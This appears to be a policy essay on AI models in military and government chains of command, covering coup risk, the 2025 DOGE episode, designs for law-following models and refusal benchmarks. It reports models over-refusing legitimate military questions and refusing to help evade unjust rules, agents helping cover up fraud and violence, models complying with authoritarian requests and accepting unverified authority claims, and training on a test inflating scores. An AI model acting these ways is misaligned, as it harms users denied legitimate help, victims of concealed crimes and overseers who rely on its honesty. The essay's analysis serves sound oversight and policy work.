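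Restricted access is now ordinary commercial practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organizations get direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The restriction has a sensible purpose, which is to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, but it also means that a company decides who has them.

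The forecasts about physical force seem the most doubtful, at least for the next few years. Drones can find and strike some targets on their own, but people still fuel them, load them and guard their bases. Singh's account, in which officers side with whoever they expect to win, suggests that a plotter might not need to replace all those people. If officers believed that a few thousand autonomous weapons would obey the plotters whatever anyone else did, many would stand aside, and AI would have helped the plotters mainly by changing what officers expected.

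Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In the earlier example, suppose four unrelated models each ran five of the 20 units and had a 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one model, and therefore at least five units, refused would be about 34 percent, close to the figure for human commanders. Four models trained to the same government specification would give less protection, because they would tend to make the same choice.

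### The federal systems takeover of 2025

Controlling a government's computers can replace some human cooperation, even without advanced AI. When President Trump took office in January 2025, he put Elon Musk in charge of a new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Rosa Brooks, who uses the episode in her wider objection to the study of civil–military relations, describes how a very small team of outside computer experts took control of federal payroll, personnel and data systems. The team started with agencies such as the Treasury and the government's central personnel office, and eventually reached nearly every agency, including the Pentagon.

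Within weeks the Trump administration had put thousands of employees on leave, announced plans to lay off hundreds of thousands, and frozen or canceled billions of dollars in spending. Senior officials lost access to their buildings and computers overnight. The administration used AI tools to help pick the programs and jobs to cut. Brooks notes that many of the same agencies had resisted orders they considered unlawful during Trump's first term, but complied quickly this time.

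A generation or two earlier, cutting off so many payments would have required clerks in hundreds of offices, any of whom could have delayed or asked for the order in writing. In 2025, so few people had to agree that the administration could remove those who objected. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, opposed giving the team access to the payment system. The administration put him on leave, and he retired.

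This was not a coup, because an elected president had authorized the team and opponents could and did sue. Trump's supporters could fairly describe it as an elected leader bringing an unelected bureaucracy under control. AI played a supporting part, since most of the team's power came from the president's backing and from systems that were already centralized. The episode is therefore good evidence that a few people with the right access can do what once took the consent of many, but it tells us little about loyal AI. Still, AI agents running the same systems would have left even fewer people to remove.

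### Three designs for a military model

A government that uses AI in place of people who could refuse an order has to decide how the model should respond to orders that may be unlawful. The model could obey every authorized user, refuse clearly unlawful orders, or follow limits set by its developer.

| | Obeys every authorized user | Refuses clearly unlawful orders | Follows its developer's limits |
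|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is unlawful | The commander and the government's lawyers | The model, applying rules from Congress and the courts | The developer, which may also forbid lawful uses |
| How errors are corrected | Someone countermands the order, or a court punishes it later | A person reviews the refusal; Congress or a court changes the rule | The developer retrains the model, or the buyer finds another |
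| How it could be abused | Anyone with valid or stolen credentials can order a crime | Someone lies about the facts or captures the body that interprets the law | A company leader, or an official who pressures the company, changes the limits |

#### Obedience

The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" suggested it wanted an obedient model. Such a model is predictable, and the person who gave the order remains responsible. But courts can punish an unlawful order only if they learn of it and still have the power to act, and a successful coup would take that power away.

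*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for a model that is loyal to its user, is restrained by the law only when its user might get caught, and has no prison sentence to fear. The paper also shows how such a model could leave a victim without a legal remedy. Suppose an AI system that runs a state prison forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner could sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, but that law applies to a "person", which the AI system is not. The medical staff may not be liable because they were deceived, and the state itself may be immune.

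#### Law-following

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want the government's AI agents to refuse orders that would break a core set of laws, mainly constitutional and criminal law, before those agents get the power to investigate, prosecute or imprison people. They do not ask for obedience to every regulation, because that could stop an agent from sending an ambulance over the speed limit in an emergency.

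The difficult part is deciding what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues consider several ways a model could do this. It could rely on its own legal reasoning, but it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them everywhere at once. It could predict how a court would rule, ignoring the chance of bribing the judge or getting a pardon, but many rules that bind the president never come before a court. It could accept the executive branch's interpretation, but then it would probably have gone along with the warrantless surveillance that government lawyers approved after 2001. They also don't want one judge to be able to change the behavior of every government model, so they suggest sending such disputes to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country.

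The facts may be as contested as the law. In 1991 the Soviet vice president falsely announced that Gorbachev was ill and declared himself acting president, as the constitution allowed if the president could not serve. A law-following model that believed him might have helped the coup plotters, but one that disbelieved every such announcement would fail to obey the lawful successor when a president really was ill.

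#### Developer limits

A developer can forbid lawful uses that a law-following model would allow, such as tracking Americans with purchased location data. But O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan prefer law as the main constraint, partly because it comes from a democratic system, and they cite the backlash when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. They still think a model needs some values beyond the law.

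Developer limits also offer little protection against the developer itself. An executive who wanted to misuse a model could have the limits trained out, and so could anyone else with the weights and the necessary skill.

### How models respond to such orders

Nobody has published a test of how the models on classified networks respond to an order to help with a coup. Tests of commercial models give a rough idea, and the results depend heavily on how openly the user states the purpose of a request.

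*The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested five models on 138 requests modeled on the methods of authoritarian governments, at six levels of disguise. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. The most disguised requests were for routine changes to software whose purpose was plain from the surrounding code, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a "social credit" database without questioning the database's purpose.

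Any design that relies on refusal has a serious weakness, since a careful plotter would divide the work into harmless-looking pieces. People have the same weakness. The courier who collected telegrams for the NSA, for example, did not know the basis for the arrangement. But a clerk who handles one piece may hear about the others over lunch, while a model has only the information that its user or the system gives it.

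Models also fail to refuse many open requests. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When users asked for help taking power from someone else, the models refused 23.6 percent of the time. The rate rose from 13.8 percent when an individual would lose power to 41.3 percent when a whole society would, so the models still helped with more than half of the requests in that last group. The requests included fiction and office politics and were not orders for a coup, but the increase suggests that models respond to how many people would lose power. The odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which could matter in a chain of command where one model passes instructions to another.

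An agent's willingness to hide a crime matters too, because a plot needs secrecy. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers asked agents to help cover up fraud and violence to protect a company. o3, GPT-5.2 and two Claude models always refused. Grok 4 helped in half of its runs, and two Gemini models helped in 80% and 90% of theirs.

People can easily fake the authority to give an order. Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, another of its models, to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify. A soldier who doubts an order can telephone headquarters, and a model needs a similar way to check, such as electronic signatures on orders.

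Models can also fail by refusing too much, and the military has reason to complain about it. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reported that public models rejected as many as 98.2 percent of legitimate questions written by veterans, and argued for military models that never refuse. But *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which used questions based on military doctrine, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never refused a valid one. The problem varies a good deal with the model and the questions, and eliminating every refusal is not the only way to fix it.

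Refusal rates also reveal little about how well a model complies with the law. In *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of 136 military scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.6 (10.3 against 8.1 percent) but complied with the laws of war less often (85 against 92 percent). Some evidence suggests that models can tell when circumstances make a task unlawful. *Evaluating Contextual Illegality* tested this with corporate tasks such as editing documents, which can become a crime during an investigation. The best models consistently did the lawful tasks and refused the unlawful ones, though others varied widely.

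A model's habit of respecting rules could even help a usurper. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time, often after acknowledging what was wrong with the rule. After a coup, models like these might decline to help citizens evade the new government's decrees.

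Developers can improve some of these results. Anthropic now uses Hall's scenarios to train and evaluate Claude, and Claude Opus 4.8 did better on them than earlier versions, according to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems. Training on a test makes the score less informative, so Hall wants new scenarios that developers have not seen. He concedes that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails.

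### Is a refusing model outside civilian control?

Hall quotes Hegseth accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A model that refuses orders, even on legal grounds, invites a similar charge because voters did not choose the people who trained it. A mistaken refusal in combat could get soldiers killed before anyone had time to appeal, and the same mistake would appear in every unit that used the model. Hall also points out that a request to improve "citizen engagement scoring" could come from an ordinary city office or from a police state, and the model may be unable to tell which.

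Civilian control has never required soldiers to carry out criminal orders, and the president is not the only civilian with authority over the military. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that Congress fund government AI agents only after agencies prove, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. A model that refused an order under such a statute would be carrying out elected lawmakers' decision. A company's own limits lack that standing, which is a good reason to prefer the law-following design for the most dangerous powers. It is unsettled whether Congress could make a model reject the president's own reading of the law, and the current Supreme Court tends to favor broad presidential power.

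This reply deals with authority better than with error. Letting the president override every refusal removes the safeguard when the president is the one breaking the law, but if nobody can override a faulty model, its mistaken refusals will stand. The problem is easier to manage for the domestic powers O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan have in mind, such as surveillance and arrests, because a judge can often rule within hours. In a firefight there is no time for a ruling, so a model used in combat should refuse only orders to commit a short list of flagrant crimes.

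Another safeguard is to let the model refuse to do a task but not prevent people from doing it. When it refuses, the officer could still give the order to people, who have their own duty to disobey criminal orders, and the system would send a record of the refusal to an inspector general and to Congress. A wrong refusal would then delay a lawful operation but not block it. This works only if enough trained people remain to do the job without the model. Congress could require a minimum number of them in the units that guard the capital or deploy inside the country, and in the offices that run the government's payroll.
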